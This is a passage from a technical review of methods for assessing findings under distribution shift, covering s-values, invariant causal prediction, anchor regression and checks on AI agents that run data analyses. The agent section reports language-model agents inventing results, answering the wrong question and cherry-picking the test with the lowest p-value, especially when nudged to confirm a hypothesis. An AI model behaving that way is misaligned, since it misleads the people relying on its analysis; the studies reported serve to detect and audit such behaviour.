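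Matching two studies on age can also move their results further apart. In one of the paper's simulations, extra reading helps students much more if they have taken calculus, but nobody recorded who had. All the students in the original study had taken it, while in the replication mostly the older ones had. Weighting the replication towards younger students to match the original therefore gives more weight to students without calculus, which widens the gap between the two estimated effects.

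The unexplained remainder may sometimes come from how the original data were analyzed rather than from a difference between populations. The correction for publication bias assumes that the original researchers didn't try several analyses and report the best one. If they did, the remainder would include the resulting inflation of their estimate.

Three pairs of experiments are a small sample, but *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) draws on 680 studies at 65 sites, from two large replication projects that tested 25 hypotheses. Again, adjusting for measured characteristics did not explain why effects differed between sites. However, the size of the measured shift did help to predict the size of the unmeasured one. An analyst can therefore use the measured shift to set a rough limit on how much the effect itself may have changed, and widen the interval accordingly. This pattern comes from social-science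 experiments, so researchers in other fields would need to check it on their own data.

### How small a shift would overturn a finding

Analysts often have data from only one population. In *The s-value*, Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021) ask how much that population would have to change before the sign of an estimate could reverse.

Suppose a treatment raises a health score by one point in 80% of patients and lowers it by one point in the other 20%. The average effect is 0.6. In a population where the two kinds of patient are equally common, it is zero. The s-value depends on how far that population is from the original one. Gupta and Rothenhäusler measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which takes the logarithm of each group's new share over its old share and averages it over the new population:

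$$D = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.8} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} = 0.22.$$

The s-value is $e^{-D}$, here 0.80. A value near 1 means that a small shift would wipe out the effect. If the treatment harmed only 5% of patients, the s-value would be 0.44. If it harmed nobody, no mixture of these patients could have an average effect of zero, and the s-value would be 0. Unlike a p-value, the s-value does not shrink as the sample grows, so an 80–20 split gives 0.80 with either 100 patients or 100,000.

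In general, many shifted populations $P$ would bring the target $\theta$ to zero, and the s-value uses the one closest to the original population $P_0$:

$$s(\theta,P_0)=\sup_{P:\,\theta(P)=0} e^{-D(P\,\|\,P_0)}.$$

Searching through all possible populations sounds hopeless, but when the target is an average of some quantity $Z$, the problem reduces to choosing one number:

$$s=\inf_\lambda \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[e^{\lambda Z}\big].$$

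The closest population weights each patient in proportion to $e^{\lambda Z}$. If the average of $Z$ is positive, the best $\lambda$ is negative, which gives more weight to patients with low values of $Z$. In the treatment example, the best $\lambda$ minimises $0.8e^{\lambda}+0.2e^{-\lambda}$. The minimum is 0.8, at $e^{\lambda}=0.5$, and the resulting weights make the two groups equally common.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating s-values above 0.6 as a warning. This is a demanding standard, since for a normally distributed quantity it covers any average within about one standard deviation of zero. They add that the threshold should depend on how much shift one expects.

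Usually only some aspects of a population change, so a directional s-value lets the distribution of one chosen variable shift while holding fixed the distribution of everything else given that variable. This can show an analyst what to measure next. For example, Boston might be considering a job programme that was tested in New York. If the estimated benefit is sensitive to the age of job seekers, it is worth finding out the average age in Boston and reweighting the New York data to match. The replication results are a reason not to expect too much from this, since the variables that researchers had measured explained so little.

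The hospital example shows why the threshold matters. In A and B, the pooled rule's expected squared error is 0.83 lower than that of $X_1$ alone. If all the noise is normally distributed, the s-value of this advantage is 0.69, high enough to be a warning. If only the noise in the lab readings can shift, the directional s-value is 0.26, low enough to look safe. The new hospital differs from A and B only in that noise, yet the pooled rule does far worse there. The smallest change in the noise that would remove the advantage has a divergence of about 1.35, while the new hospital's analyser has a divergence of about 15. The directional s-value correctly implies that removing the advantage takes a moderate shift, but it doesn't measure how large a shift to expect.

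An s-value of 0 can mislead too. Gupta and Rothenhäusler computed s-values for Anscombe's quartet, four tiny datasets with the same fitted slope and the same p-value. In one of them, ten of the eleven points share a single value of $X$, so the slope depends entirely on the eleventh. Its s-value is nevertheless 0, which indicates the greatest possible stability. The method reweights the observed points but never moves them, and no reweighting of these eleven produces a flat line, although moving the eleventh point down far enough would.

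*Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) allows both altering the features of cases and changing how common cases are. It gives each kind of change its own penalty and looks for the perturbation with the smallest total penalty that raises a model's average loss to a level the user has chosen. An infinite penalty on altering features leaves only reweighting, as with the s-value. If the penalty on reweighting is infinite instead, only altered inputs remain, such as those from a faulty analyser or an attacker. The user has to set the relative size of the two penalties, and changing it can reverse the ranking of two models.

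### AI agents that run the whole analysis

An AI agent built on a language model can now clean a dataset, choose a statistical model, run it and write up the conclusion, so repeating an analysis hundreds of times costs far less than recruiting 29 teams. Bertran and colleagues ran nearly 5,000 such analyses with four language models on three datasets, one of them the red-card records. They told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate, so disagreements could not come from answering different questions. The results still varied widely, and on a dataset about television news and political views, the estimates ranged from negative to positive.

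They also varied the agents' instructions. Telling agents that the hypothesis was plausible rather than implausible made only a modest difference, but openly encouraging them to search for a favourable analysis made a large one. Depending on the dataset, the share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between those given this encouragement and those told that the hypothesis was implausible.

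A separate AI auditor read the full record of every run and rejected about a third of them for faults such as invented results or the wrong target quantity. It rejected more than half of the runs that had been told to seek confirmation and just over a fifth of the rest. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap between results under different instructions but did not close it. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four models doing the analyses, so it could have missed some of the same errors they did.

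Researchers can also use AI agents to test a published result. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the red-card study and let them fill in the missing details. The new estimates clustered around the team's own, so those details had little effect on the result.

The choices that matter are hard to list in advance. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that when Bertran and colleagues sorted 1,120 of their agents' decisions into a fixed list of types, about a third did not fit, and in one example an unlisted decision changed the conclusion. Other researchers have restricted agents to seven predefined choices, which makes the variation easier to analyse but misses any variation that other choices would cause.

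Agents also disagree when given the same instructions. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* tested six models from three providers on one task, and it recommends running any such analysis many times. Each model wrote its code in a single pass, so agents that can notice and correct their errors may behave differently.

### Two checks for AI-run analyses

Variation in the agent's answers does not show whether it has found anything in the data. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by also running the agent on data that contain nothing to find. Bin Yu is a co-author, and the method applies PCS.

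The user supplies a dataset and a yes-or-no question, and the agent answers on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The researchers then test five changes that should not affect a competent analyst: adding irrelevant variables, replacing the column names with generic labels, shuffling the column names, beginning the question by asserting that the answer is yes, and beginning it by asserting that the answer is no. They run the agent 20 times with each change, which gives 100 answers. They get another 100 in the same way from a copy of the data in which they have shuffled the values within every column. This destroys any relationship between the variables, so the agent should no longer say yes.

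The Yes check asks whether the average answer on the real data is reliably above 50, using a bootstrap test at the 5% level. The Overlap check compares the distribution of answers on the real data, $f_{\text{alt}}$, with that on the shuffled data, $f_{\text{null}}$:

$$\text{OVL}=\int \min\big(f_{\text{alt}}(x),\,f_{\text{null}}(x)\big)\,dx.$$

An overlap of 0 means the agent never gives the same answers to real data as to noise, and 1 means it responds to both alike. The researchers required an overlap below 0.2.

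To validate the checks, they made artificial outcomes with known signal strength. They took a linear regression's predictions from the real features and added enough random noise for the features to explain 0%, 1% or 10% of the variance. As the signal grew, the agent's answers became more positive and overlapped less with its answers on shuffled data. The answers moved the other way on two datasets, where the question asked about one direction and the true relationship ran in the opposite one.

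They then tested OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.2-Codex, on 11 real datasets from a benchmark called BLADE. Five passed both checks, and on the other six a positive conclusion was poorly supported. On five of those six, the agent's average answer was already on the "no" side, so failing the checks does not mean that the agent usually made a false claim. The sixth, on Californian schools, had an average of 55.8 but failed because its overlap was 0.28. A dataset on mortgage lending had a slightly lower average, 53.5, but passed because its overlap was only 0.10. Relying on one run is risky because every dataset had at least one run that gave a positive answer.

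Verdicts on borderline cases depend on settings the user chooses. The schools dataset would have passed with an overlap threshold of 0.3. When the researchers replaced the shuffled data with data in which the features explained 1% of the variance, the mortgage and red-card datasets no longer passed both checks. Most verdicts settled within five runs, but those for the schools, mortgage and red-card datasets needed many more. One of the five changes, shuffling the column names, is also debatable, because even a careful analyst may be unable to work out which column is which.

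An agent's stated confidence was a poor substitute for repeated runs. A second agent reviewed each analysis and estimated how many of 100 reruns would give a more positive answer. Its estimates correlated with the actual share at 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data. When the analyzing agent did find a strong relationship in shuffled data, it had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value.

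Human analysts were no more consistent than the agent. Three data scientists scored the 29 original red-card reports on the same scale, and 76% counted as a yes, compared with 86% of the agent's runs. The human conclusions were spread more evenly over the scale, while the agent's clustered around 70 and around 40.

Rewolinski and colleagues point out that a conclusion can be stable and still biased. The comparison with shuffled data catches an agent that says yes to anything, but not one that misinterprets a real pattern. Suppose illness raises a lab reading, and someone gives an agent the records of hospitals A and B and asks whether a higher reading makes patients more ill. Severity and the reading are strongly correlated, so an agent that mistakes correlation for causation will say yes under all five changes. Shuffling removes the correlation, so the agent then says no, and its false conclusion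 passes both checks.

Recalibrating an analyser would reveal the error, and records from the new hospital, where the coefficient on the lab reading is much lower, would at least raise doubts. More runs would not help, nor would a second model that makes the same mistake.

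## Testing whether a relationship is the same in every environment

A causal relationship usually stays the same when something else in the system changes, so records from a hospital with a different analyser can expose a false causal claim. The economist Trygve Haavelmo used this idea in 1943. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, quotes his example of a model with one equation each for consumption, private investment and national income. In the example, a government adjusts its spending to hold income at a chosen level. To predict consumption under this policy, Haavelmo changed the income equation and kept the other two. Pearl traces every current formal account of causal inference back to this step.

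The other equations sometimes change. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas blamed the failed forecasts of 1960s macroeconomic models on relationships that shifted with the policy regime. Pearl replies that a policy with side effects is a different intervention from one without them, and that anyone asking about the policy has to specify its side effects.

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses stable relationships to find causes, whereas Haavelmo had reasoned from causes to stable relationships. Bühlmann suggests that nobody had seriously tried to find causes this way before because it takes large datasets to establish that a relationship is stable.

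### Why direct causes pass the test

Let $S$ be a subset of the features. It satisfies the invariance assumption if the distribution of the outcome given those features is equal in all environments:

$$P^e(Y \mid X_S = x) = P^{e'}(Y \mid X_S = x)\quad\text{for all environments } e, e' \text{ and all values } x.$$

In a linear model, this means that the regression of $Y$ on $X_S$ has the same coefficients and error distribution in every environment.

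The direct causes of $Y$, written $\mathrm{PA}$ for "parents", satisfy the assumption if no environment acts on $Y$ directly. The proof is short. The structural assignment for the outcome is $Y \leftarrow f(X_{\mathrm{PA}}, \varepsilon)$, with noise $\varepsilon$ independent of the causes. Environments may change any other assignment, but not $f$ or the distribution of $\varepsilon$. Among cases with $X_{\mathrm{PA}}=x$, the outcome equals $f(x,\varepsilon)$, and by independence $\varepsilon$ has its usual distribution among them. Therefore

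$$P^e(Y\le y \mid X_{\mathrm{PA}}=x) = P\big(f(x,\varepsilon)\le y\big),$$

and the right-hand side is the same in every environment.

The proof applies only if the analyst includes all the direct causes. If age also affects severity and the analyst leaves it out, a hospital with older patients will have more severe illness at the same dose of toxin. The relationship between an indirect cause and the outcome can also differ between environments. If the toxin makes patients ill only by damaging the liver, the link between dose and severity will be weaker wherever doctors give a drug that protects the liver.

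### The algorithm

Invariant causal prediction (ICP), the method of Peters and colleagues, has three steps:

1. For every subset $S$ of the features, including the empty set, test the hypothesis that $S$ satisfies the invariance assumption, at significance level $\alpha$.
2. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject.
3. Report the features that belong to every subset kept.

The faster of their two tests fits one linear regression to the pooled data, then uses a t-test to compare the mean error between environments and an F-test to compare the variance of the errors. The slower test fits a regression to the data from all environments but one and checks how well it predicts the data from the one left out.

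The hospital example has four subsets to test. The table shows what a separate regression in each hospital would give with unlimited data.

| Features | Coefficients in A | Coefficients in B | Error variance in A | Error variance in B | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2 | 5 | No |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| $X_2$ | 0.952 | 0.943 | 0.095 | 0.283 | No |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.231 and 0.769 | 0.091 | 0.231 | No |

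Only $\{X_1\}$ passes the test, so ICP returns $X_1$. When the lab reading is the only predictor, its coefficients are almost equal in the two hospitals, but $\{X_2\}$ fails because the error variance is three times as large in B.

### A guarantee without identifiability

If the test is valid and no environment acts on $Y$ directly, the reported set $\hat S$ satisfies

$$P(\hat S \subseteq \mathrm{PA}) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

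With $\alpha=0.05$, ICP selects a feature that is not a direct cause at most 5% of the time. The set of true causes passes its test with probability at least $1-\alpha$. When it passes, it is one of the sets ICP intersects, so the result contains only true causes. Errors in the other tests cannot invalidate this guarantee, so the analyst does not need to correct for multiple testing.

Other causal discovery methods usually have to assume identifiability, meaning that enough data would single out the true causes. ICP does not need this assumption. When the data cannot distinguish between several explanations, several subsets of features pass the invariance test, and ICP keeps only the features they all share. With a single environment, even the empty set is trivially invariant, so ICP reports no causes.

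Suppose $X_1$ has variance 1 in both hospitals. The severity then has variance 2 in both, so the empty set passes as well. Since $\{X_1\}$ and the empty set share no feature, ICP identifies no causes. The difference between the analysers lets ICP reject every set containing the lab reading, but it provides no evidence that $X_1$ is a cause. Peters and colleagues point out that, in general, intervening on an effect of $Y$ can only rule that effect out as a cause. They prove that ICP finds all the causes in a linear model with normally distributed noise if, for example, there is a separate intervention on each variable other than $Y$. In some causal structures, one intervention on the right cause is enough.

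Prediction error could help to choose among the surviving sets, and *Efficient Identification of Direct Causal Parents via Invariance and Minimum Error Testing* (2024) combines it with invariance. If $X_1$ had the same variance in both environments, choosing the set with the lowest error would give the right answer, since $\{X_1\}$ has an error of 1 and the empty set an error of 2. But if A and B have equally good analysers, with $v=0.1$ in both, and differ only in the variance of $X_1$, then both $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_1,X_2\}$ are invariant, and the larger set has a much lower error, 0.09. In the new hospital, where $v$ is 10, the larger set's error would be 8.3. ICP would still report only $X_1$. Choosing by error is safe only if the environments have also disturbed the effects of $Y$.

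ICP reports fewer variables when samples are small, because the test rejects fewer sets and ICP reports only the variables that appear in every remaining set. With equally good analysers, the coefficient on the lab reading alone is 0.952 in A and 0.980 in B. A test at the 5% level would need about 650 patients from each hospital to detect this difference four times out of five. Whenever the test missed it, neither $\{X_1\}$ nor $\{X_2\}$ would be rejected, and ICP would report nothing.

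Peters and colleagues tested how much ICP's caution limits its ability to find causes, using 100 simulated settings with 1,000 datasets each. ICP kept its rate of false selections within 5%, while every other method reached 40% or more in some settings. But ICP recovered the exact set of causes most often in only 23 settings, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, which uses noise that is not normally distributed to identify causes.

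### Yeast genes and school pupils

The best-known application uses activity measurements for 6,170 yeast genes. One environment consisted of 160 samples of ordinary yeast, and the other of 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. Peters and colleagues took each gene in turn as the outcome and looked for genes that influence it. They held back a third of the deletion strains at a time to check the predictions. A prediction that gene $a$ influences gene $b$ counted as correct if deleting $a$ moved the activity of $b$ into the top or bottom 1% of its distribution in ordinary yeast.

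Six of the eight ICP predictions that could be checked were correct. Random guessing would be right 9.2% of the time and would get more than four out of eight right less than once in a thousand attempts. Only one or two of each competing method's top eight predictions were correct.

Six successes are few, given that more than 800,000 of the roughly nine million checkable pairs count as real effects by the same criterion. That criterion is lenient, because it includes indirect effects, and about 2% of unrelated pairs would meet it by chance. The results also depended on the settings. To guard against a wrong model, the researchers had discarded any gene for which even the best-fitting subset had a p-value below 0.1. When they lowered this cutoff to 0.01, ICP made 21 predictions, and 9 were correct.

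Bühlmann reports a later analysis that combined ICP with stability selection, which reruns a method on many subsamples and ranks findings by how often they recur. The five highest-ranked predictions were all correct, as were seven of the top nine. PCS recommends a similar approach, but the perturbations here include a real difference between environments as well as resampling.

Sometimes an analyst can create environments from a single dataset. Peters and colleagues divided 4,739 American high-school pupils by whether they lived more or less than ten miles from a four-year college, and asked what leads pupils to complete a degree. Of the 8,192 possible subsets of predictors, 1,565 passed. ICP's confidence interval for each coefficient covers the intervals from all the subsets that passed. At the 90% level, only the intervals for test score and father's degree excluded zero. A higher test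 score made a degree more likely, and having a father without a degree made it less likely. No experiment was available to check either finding.

The variable used for splitting must not be an effect of the outcome. Distance to a college is safe in this respect because it comes before the degree. Splitting one hospital's patients by lab readings would invalidate the guarantee, because the sicker patients would mostly end up in one group and the true causes would no longer pass the test.

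### Limits and extensions

The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, and 30 features give more than a billion. ICP can stop early if the empty set passes, but otherwise it may have to test every subset. For the yeast data, Peters and colleagues used a prediction algorithm to pick ten candidate genes for each outcome and tested subsets of at most three, which leaves 176 subsets per outcome. If this screening misses a true cause with probability at most $\alpha$, the guarantee weakens from $1-\alpha$ to $1-2\alpha$.

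Some newer methods avoid screening. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) reports high precision and moderate recall on the yeast data, and better results than invariance methods that have to screen first. *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (2025) examined ten target genes from the same experiment. The method's selections mostly agreed with previously validated effects, but it selected nothing for some genes.

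*Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search over subsets with random sampling. Each feature gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the sampler is more likely to draw weights for which the average loss over environments plus $\lambda$ times its variance is small. The method uses ICP only as a soft preference for features that look invariant. The selected features predicted better under distribution shift than those from standard selection methods, but the method has no guarantee like ICP's. Its selection can also depend heavily on $\lambda$. In the hospital example, using both features gives errors of 0.091 and 0.231. Their average is low and their variance is tiny, so this criterion alone would rank both features above $X_1$ unless $\lambda$ exceeded about 170.

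Hidden confounders, which affect both a feature and the outcome but do not appear in the data, are a problem for all these methods. Suppose frailty is a hidden confounder with variance 0.5, and each unit of it raises both $X_1$ and the severity by one unit. The slope of severity on $X_1$ is then 1.5 in A and 1.125 in B, so $\{X_1\}$ fails along with the other three sets, and ICP reports nothing. Bühlmann notes that a weaker guarantee holds in such cases, namely that with probability at least $1-\alpha$, everything ICP reports is at least an indirect cause of $Y$. This requires faithfulness, the assumption that separate causal effects do not cancel exactly. *Causal Dantzig* (2017) allows for hidden variables in linear models if the environments act by adding something to the variables. In Bühlmann's comparison on the yeast data, only causal Dantzig and ICP did better than guessing.

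When an environment acts on $Y$ directly, ICP also avoids naming false causes, given large samples and faithfulness. If hospital B adopts a treatment that cuts the effect of $X_1$ by a quarter, the slope on $X_1$ is 1 in A and 0.75 in B, which rules out $X_1$ alone. The variance of severity is 2 in A and 3.25 in B, which rules out the empty set. The two sets that contain the lab reading fail as before, so no subset is invariant and ICP reports nothing. For cases where only a few environments act on $Y$, Peters and colleagues suggest keeping any subset that is invariant across all but a chosen number of environments, which requires more than two hospitals.

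An empty answer is safe but of little use for prediction. It is also likely in large datasets, where the test will detect even a trivial departure from invariance. Anchor regression, which Bühlmann presents as a way to relax the conditions, accepts approximate invariance and protects against shifts of limited size. In linear models, ICP concerns the average outcome and the errors around it, while *Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments* (2026) applies the idea to quantiles of the outcome.

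ICP needs the data but not a trained model. Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, start from an already trained model. They replace a feature's values with values from a reference environment, measure how much the predictions change, and repeat this for at least two other environments. If the size of the change differs between environments, they label the feature spurious. On bike-sharing data, the method recovered six of eight causal features. It assumes that the distribution of the causal features stays the same, an assumption the hospital example violates. With B as the reference and A and the new hospital as the other two environments, $X_1$ would also count as spurious, because it varies less in A than in the other hospitals.

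The score is also doubtful because, in a linear model, the size of the coefficient cancels out, so the score depends only on how the feature's own distribution shifts. An effect of $Y$ whose distribution did not change would be mistaken for a cause. Vlontzos and colleagues show that ICP can detect a spurious feature that shifts up in one environment and down by the same amount in another, relative to the reference, while their method cannot.

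### Must a robust agent know the causes?

ICP uses environments to find causes. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a converse, that an agent that does well under a large enough family of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. An agent here is anything that makes a decision to maximise some utility, including a classifier that chooses a label. An agent's regret in an environment is how far its expected utility falls short of the best achievable there with the same observations.

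The theorem requires strong assumptions. The agent's decision must not change the environment in ways that affect its utility, which is true of most prediction tasks but not of steering a robot. The best decision rule must differ between at least some environments. Above all, the agent must have low regret after every local intervention on every variable in the environment, and after every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable in a way that depends only on that variable's value, for example by fixing it or adding a constant. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which shift has taken place, which makes the result stronger because any agent that copes with unannounced shifts can also cope with announced ones.

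Under these premises, except in finely tuned cases, the decisions of an agent with zero regret determine the full causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence its utility. If the agent has a small regret $\delta$, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to $\delta$, and the recovered graph may omit weak causal links.

The proof finds the mixtures of interventions at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent has to guess, without seeing a patient, whether the patient is severely or mildly ill, and a high dose of the toxin causes severe illness 80% of the time. An experimenter tells the agent that a share $q$ of patients received a high dose and that the rest were made mildly ill by other means. The chance of severe illness is $0.8q$, so the best guess switches from "mild" to "severe" when $q$ passes 0.625. Someone who knows only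 where the agent switched can divide 0.5 by 0.625 to recover the 80%. Doing the same for a low dose gives a second probability, and if the two differ, the dose affects the illness. Fixing the lab reading at a high or low value would give the same probability both times, because the reading is only an effect.

Richens and Everitt tested the recovery procedure on 1,000 small random environments with two hidden variables. When they allowed the agent more regret, the recovered models were less accurate.

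Low regret is a stricter requirement than the stable error that comes from predicting with ICP's causes. The rule $\hat Y = X_1$ has an error of 1 in every hospital, but the best linear rule in hospital A has an error of 0.09, so the causal rule has a large regret there. An agent with low regret everywhere has to use the lab reading where the analyser is good and mostly ignore it where the analyser is bad. It must therefore know how the reading depends on the illness, as well as what causes the illness. The family of shifts is also wider, since it includes interventions on $Y$ itself, which ICP excludes. It still leaves out an adversary who chooses the change in one feature based on the values of the others, because such a change is not local.

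The theorem implies that if an algorithm has plenty of data on two variables from one environment but cannot tell which causes the other, it cannot guarantee low regret under all these shifts. More data of the same kind would not change this. Richens and Everitt call the agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that somebody could compute the model from the agent's decisions across all the shifts. This does not establish that the agent stores the model in any recognisable form, since a huge table listing the right decision for every shift would also qualify.

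Later work has mostly tried to extend the result. Richens and Everitt assumed that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, but they expected that this assumption only made the proofs easier. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up paper which, according to its title, shows that the result holds "even under mediation", when the decision does affect the environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) makes a related argument about agents that can achieve many goals, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) examines what any agent must know to perform well under uncertainty.

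Other authors cite the theorem with fewer qualifications. *Position* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) argues that causal models can reconcile goals such as fairness, privacy and robustness. It first states that robustness implies causality "under certain conditions", but later omits the conditions and states that agents robust across environments must implicitly learn causal world models. The conditions make a large difference, because a predictor that only has to keep the same error when hospitals change their analysers can ignore the lab reading and needs no model of how the reading comes about. Richens and Everitt themselves expect an agent that is robust to fewer shifts to have learned only part of the causal structure.

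## Protection against shifts of limited size

The rule $\hat Y = X_1$ has an error of 1 in every hospital, however bad the analyser, but it gives up too much accuracy if every analyser in use is fairly good. Bühlmann shows that, among linear rules, the one that uses the direct causes has the lowest worst-case risk when environments may change the features by any amount but don't change the outcome's own mechanism. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019) object in *Anchor regression* that real changes are seldom arbitrarily large, and that guarding against arbitrarily large changes makes predictions worse in ordinary conditions.

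### The best weight for a known limit

Suppose regulators close any laboratory whose noise variance $v$ exceeds a limit $V$. A rule that adds a share $w$ of the difference $X_2-X_1$ to $X_1$ has an expected squared error of $(1-w)^2+w^2v$. This rises with $v$, so the worst permitted hospital is the one with $v=V$. The derivative there, $-2(1-w)+2wV$, is zero at

$$w=\frac{1}{1+V},\qquad\text{where the worst-case error is}\quad \frac{V}{1+V}.$$

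With $V=1$, both features get a weight of 0.5 and the error never exceeds 0.5, half the error from using $X_1$ alone. Setting $V$ to 0.2, the average in the training data, gives pooled least squares. As $V$ grows, $w$ shrinks towards zero and the rule approaches the causal one.

| Rule | Weight on $X_2$ | Hospital A | Hospital B | $v=1$ | $v=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled least squares | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 6.97 |
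| Limit $V=1$ | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 2.75 |
| Limit $V=10$ | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| $X_1$ alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rule for $V=1$ is not invariant, since its error depends on the hospital, but its error is lower than that of $X_1$ alone where $v$ is below 3 and higher where $v$ is above 3. Setting the limit too high also raises the worst error. If no analyser is worse than $v=1$, allowing for $v=10$ gives a worst error of 0.83 instead of 0.50.

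### Anchor regression

A limit like $V$ is usually unknown, and many features can shift at once. With anchor regression, the analyst chooses only how strong the protection is. The differences between the training environments determine which kinds of shift the protection covers.

An anchor is a variable, such as the hospital or the date, that influences the other variables but is not influenced by them (it is exogenous). For a linear rule with coefficients $b$, let $\mu_e(b)$ be the average of $Y-X^\top b$ in environment $e$, $\sigma_e^2(b)$ its variance there, and $\pi_e$ the environment's share of the data. Anchor regression minimises

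$$\sum_e \pi_e\,\sigma_e^2(b)\;+\;\gamma\sum_e \pi_e\,\mu_e(b)^2.$$

The first term measures how much the rule's errors vary within environments. The second measures how far its predictions are too high or too low on average in each environment. With $\gamma=1$ the two add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is least squares. With $\gamma=0$ the method ignores differences between the environments' averages. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity it becomes two-stage least squares, a technique from economics that estimates an effect using only the variation in $X$ that the anchor produces.

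An example from the paper makes the role of $\gamma$ visible. A hidden variable $H$ affects both the feature and the outcome:

$$X\leftarrow A+H+\varepsilon_X,\qquad Y\leftarrow X+2H+\varepsilon_Y.$$

The anchor $A$ is $+1$ in half the data and $-1$ in the other half, and $H$ and both noise terms have variance 1. The causal effect of $X$ is 1, but least squares gives a slope of 1.67 because $X$ also carries information about $H$. For a slope of $1+c$, the anchor loss is

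$$(2-c)^2+c^2+1+\gamma c^2.$$

If the anchor is replaced with a fixed shift that moves $X$ by $t$ units, the expected squared error is the same expression with $t^2$ in place of $\gamma$. Minimising the anchor loss with $\gamma=5$ therefore minimises the largest expected squared error over all shifts of up to $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$ units.

| Slope | No shift | Shift of 1.8 | Worst shift up to 2.24 |
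|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 5.44 |
| Anchor regression with $\gamma=5$, 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 4.43 |
| Causal effect, 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this equality holds in general for linear structural causal models. Write $\delta$ for a shift added to the variables, $M$ for the matrix of the anchor's effects on them, and $\mathbb{E}_\delta$ for an average in the shifted population. For every $b$, the anchor loss equals

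$$\sup_{\delta\in C^\gamma}\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[(Y-X^\top b)^2\big],\qquad C^\gamma=\{\delta:\ \delta\delta^\top\preceq\gamma\,M\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\,M^\top\}.$$

The matrix inequality limits the shift in any direction to $\sqrt\gamma$ times the typical shift between training environments in that direction. If the environments never differed in some direction, the theorem offers no protection against shifts in that direction, however large $\gamma$ is.

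Invariant causal prediction requires that no environment acts on $Y$ directly. Anchor regression allows such direct effects and also lets the anchor act on hidden variables, but its coefficients then lose their causal meaning. In these cases, the causal effect may not be the best predictor. When Rothenhäusler and colleagues shifted the hidden variable instead of $X$, the causal slope had a larger error than least squares or anchor regression with $\gamma=5$ at every size of shift.

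### Bicycles, intensive care and taxis

Rothenhäusler and colleagues tried the method on 17,379 hours of bicycle rental data from Washington, D.C. They predicted rentals from temperature, felt temperature, humidity and wind speed, and used the date as the anchor, so that each day was an environment. They trained on four of five consecutive blocks of time and tested on the fifth. With $\gamma$ at about 2, the 90th percentile of the daily error was 10% lower than with least squares. They chose that $\gamma$ on the same held-out blocks they used to measure the gain, so the 10% is probably somewhat optimistic. For the 5th percentile, the days that were easiest to predict, the best $\gamma$ was about 0.35, which gives less protection than least squares.

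The largest test so far covers 400,000 patients in nine intensive-care databases from three continents. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) predicted the blood level of creatinine, a marker of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. At favourable values of $\gamma$, a version of the method built from decision trees reduced the squared error by around 1% on four of the databases and by around 3% on one from a Chinese children's hospital. These gains are small, but for some databases, a model trained only on local patients would have needed about twice as many patients to match them. The method also helped when the researchers used diagnosis codes as anchors. The theory does not cover these codes because hospitals assign them at the end of a stay, so they are not exogenous.

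The penalty handles rare shifts poorly because it averages over environments. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, gives an example in which 90% of the data come from environments that shift one feature by one unit and 10% from environments that shift another feature by three units. The average squared shift is 0.9 for both features. Covering the three-unit shift therefore requires $\gamma=10$, which also guards against three-unit shifts in the first feature, although none occurred. Londschien replaces the average in the penalty with an average over the worst share $\alpha$ of environments (the conditional value at risk, or CVaR). With $\alpha=0.1$, $\gamma=1$ is enough.

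He tested this on New York taxi fares, training on six million trips from July 2019 and testing on trips from April 2020, early in the pandemic. Each of the 261 pickup zones was an environment. Lowering $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ together reduced the error in the worst tenth of zones while the average error stayed about the same. But a smaller $\alpha$ makes the estimates noisier, because fewer environments determine the penalty. If the shifts have an elliptical distribution, such as the normal, ordinary anchor regression is the better choice.

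### Shifts in variance

Anchor regression adds no protection in the hospital example, because the basic method protects only against shifts in means, and hospitals A and B differ in their variances. All variables have mean zero in both hospitals, so $\mu_e(b)$ is zero for every rule and the penalty vanishes. The result is pooled least squares, with its weight of 0.83 on the lab reading, whatever the value of $\gamma$.

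Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, extend the idea to changes in variance. Their method, distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG), compares the whole risk $R_e(b)$ of each environment with the lowest risk in any of them:

$$\min_e R_e(b)+\gamma\sum_e\omega_e\big(R_e(b)-\min_{e'}R_{e'}(b)\big),$$

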